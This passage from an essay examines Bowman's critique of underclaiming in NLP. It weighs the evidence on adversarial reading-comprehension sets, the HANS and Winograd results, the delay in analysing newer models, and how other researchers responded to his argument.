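Bowman emphasizes that error rates on the adversarial sets had halved by 2019. A better measure of reliance on shortcuts is how far a model's score drops when a misleading cue is added. On AddSent, that drop shrank from 42 points to 20, so the newer models were much harder to distract as well as better at SQuAD in general.

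The newer models were still easier to distract than people. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered XLNet's score by 12 points and people's by about 3. The AddSent test somewhat exaggerates the remaining weakness because it keeps the worst of up to five answers. People's scores fell by 13 points on it, and Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to ordinary slips, which become more likely with each extra attempt.

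Bowman's choice of ReasoNet also makes the improvement look larger. Another 2017 model, Mnemonic Reader, scored 78.5 on SQuAD and 46.6 on AddSent, a drop of 32 points. Jia and Liang suspected it was harder to fool because part of its network links distant pieces of text.

Most of the improvement in Bowman's table came with pretraining, between ReasoNet and BERT. BERT Base and XLNet Base are about the same size, so the table gives little evidence that making models larger reduces distraction.

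Bowman wrote that he knew of no results from more recent models on these sets, but results for a larger model existed. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that RoBERTa Large scored 72.3 on AddSent and 79.3 on AddOneSent. Training meant to make the model more robust raised these scores to 75.5 and 81.4, still below the human scores. *InfoBERT* (2020) also tested RoBERTa Large on both sets and found that a different robustness method helped substantially. Scores can also vary between studies. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports only about 52 and 64 for BERT with its own robustness method, though it may have marked answers more strictly.

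### A disputed citation

Bowman quotes Linzen's *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) as an example of how researchers misused the 2017 result. Linzen, a co-author of the HANS study, wrote that when "current deep learning systems" face data unlike their training data, their behaviour is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". He cited Jia and Liang (2017), who tested no pretrained language model.

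Bowman doesn't mention that the same sentence also cites the HANS study, which tested BERT, so Linzen did have evidence about a pretrained model. But by May 2020, BERT was well behind the best models. Linzen reports that Google's T5 averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT. Neither of the studies he cited had tested a model that strong, so Bowman was right that the word "current" needed more support.

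But Linzen mainly argued for models that learn language from about as much text as people do, and that argument doesn't depend on whether the newest models still fail. He estimated that T5 had trained on about 130 billion words, whereas a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. If a model stops making a mistake only after training on a thousand times as much text as a person encounters, it may no longer rely on a shortcut, but it still doesn't learn as people do.

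### Three years behind

Bowman thought that even researchers who studied pretrained models usually studied old ones. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. After peer review, he did a similar count for EMNLP, a conference held in late 2021, and found a median gap of two years.

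Ten papers from one conference track are a small sample, but the delay can mislead someone who reviews the literature. They will compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of models two or three years older, and may conclude that the successes must be illusory. Bowman acknowledges that there are good reasons for the delay, since careful analysis takes time and researchers may need an older model to confirm that they can reproduce an earlier finding.

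He was less sympathetic to papers that tested only BERT. RoBERTa and the later DeBERTa work so much like BERT that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on them unchanged. The HANS results described earlier support his view, since RoBERTa relied on word overlap much less than the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues had tested.

Bowman's example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", for instance, "he" is probably Jim. On the SuperGLUE version, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

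*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which Bowman had co-written a year earlier, gives a reason to distrust this contrast. It investigated why the best score had jumped from 64% with BERT to 89% with RoBERTa. The two models had been tested in different formats. BERT classified whether the pronoun referred to a marked name, one name at a time, while RoBERTa compared how well each candidate fitted a blank in place of the pronoun.

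Liu and colleagues tested both models in both formats. Switching from the old format to the new one raised accuracy on the validation questions by 10.5 points for BERT and 21.1 points for RoBERTa. RoBERTa still scored higher than BERT in the same format, so the models did differ, but Liu and colleagues saw little other evidence that reasoning had improved as much as the scores had. Some of DeBERTa's lead over BERT may also come from the format. DeBERTa's score of 96% can't rule out shortcuts, but it is a good reason to analyse the model, which is all Bowman was asking for.

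### Why GPT-3 was harder to study

Researchers could download BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and run them on their own machines. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's weights. It offered the model through a paid online service, at first only to users it approved.

Even researchers with access to GPT-3 couldn't use many of the methods in the shortcut literature. A probe needs the model's internal representations, which OpenAI's service didn't provide. Nobody outside OpenAI could remove selected examples from GPT-3's training data and retrain the model, as Tu and colleagues had done with smaller models.

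Prompting also made large tests expensive, because the service charged by the token. HANS has 30,000 items. If a prompt contains sixteen solved examples and one new question, at about 40 tokens each, the model has to process about 680 tokens per item, or about 20 million for the whole set. A fine-tuned model processes only the new question, or about 1.2 million tokens in total. GPT-3's answers could also change with the order of the examples, so a careful researcher would have to repeat the test several times.

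Linzen had already described a division between groups with the engineering skill and computing power to build record-breaking models and groups that documented how those models failed. GPT-3 widened that division, which explains why critics seldom tested the model scaling advocates cared about most. But RoBERTa was free to download, so a paper that tested only BERT didn't have this excuse.

### Weak evidence of other kinds

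Bowman also objected to claims about models' abilities that weren't based on any test. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they defined as a connection between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepted this under some definitions of meaning. But the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks, and a translation system could be excellent while lacking meaning in this sense. He found researchers citing the argument as if it were experimental evidence. One group cited it for the claim that large fine-tuned models succeed simply by exploiting biased patterns better, which is the shortcut objection.

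Bowman had a related worry about test sets such as ANLI, whose writers kept the questions that a particular model got wrong. A model that is right 99% of the time would score zero on a set made from its errors, so the score is a poor measure of its ability. In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he adds that similar models will also do badly, which distorts comparisons. He still considers such questions useful for training models and studying how they behave. The criticism doesn't apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues built it around a rule and didn't select items that BERT had failed.

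### What Bowman conceded

Bowman accepts that the original work of Jia and Liang, Niven and Kao, and McCoy and colleagues exposed surprising brittleness in widely used models, and that ordinary testing methods had encouraged unrealistic claims. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also say that unreliable and biased systems score too highly on standard benchmarks.

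In a podcast interview (Potts, 2023), he described the same problem in his own dataset, SNLI. He said its captions were so uniform that a model could learn specific associations, such as that a frisbee and a dog imply being outdoors. He and his colleagues therefore built MultiNLI from ten kinds of text but supplied training data for only five. To his surprise, models usually did about as well on the other five. He suspects that their shortcuts worked there too.

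Bowman says there is no reliable way to remove models' racial and gender biases, and no reason to believe that larger models will resolve the problem satisfactorily. He worries that underclaiming makes bias harder to address, because a company whose biased system works well for its own purposes won't trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He also expects cheaper computing power to keep improving models for years, and fears that a field that underrates them will be unprepared for the harm they could do.

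As a remedy, he proposes that anyone reporting a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He deliberately proposes no matching rule for successes, arguing that developers try to reproduce earlier successes in new models and eliminate earlier failures. This is reasonable for abilities that a test measures well. But if a model succeeded through a shortcut, its successor may reproduce the high score the same way, so reports of success need similar care.

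### How others responded

When Bowman shared a draft online, one reader agreed with his criticism of particular papers but doubted that fear of hype had caused the mistakes. Researchers in many fields have other reasons to understate what existing systems can do. A new method looks better beside a weak rival, and a paper seems more important if its problem is still unsolved. Researchers also copy conventional citations without checking them. The reader pointed out that one of the papers Bowman criticized cited Jia and Liang to introduce its own solution, which would be an odd way to dampen hype. On this view, underclaiming also leads researchers to waste effort on problems that newer models have already solved.

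Bowman replied that an earlier draft had said much the same. He had chosen the kinder explanation partly so that the people he was criticizing would keep reading, and he conceded that it was a little too kind. He also noted that a growing share of NLP papers analyse existing models and have no new method to promote, so those incentives apply less to them.

Some NLP researchers later endorsed his argument. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, agree that underclaiming could discourage detailed study of how models work. They add that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, since the test may be a poor way of eliciting it, and they recommend asking each question several times and in different words. But they are similarly cautious about successes, because a model might pass a reasoning test through some relation between the wording of the question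 and the answer, which was the critics' worry.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI in public deliberation, calls underclaiming a reasonable counterweight to hype but criticizes it for dwelling on adversarial examples and says it can overshadow acceptable results in more typical situations. Those results matter to someone deciding whether to use a model, but they can't answer the shortcut objection, because a model that relies on shortcuts can also do well in typical cases.
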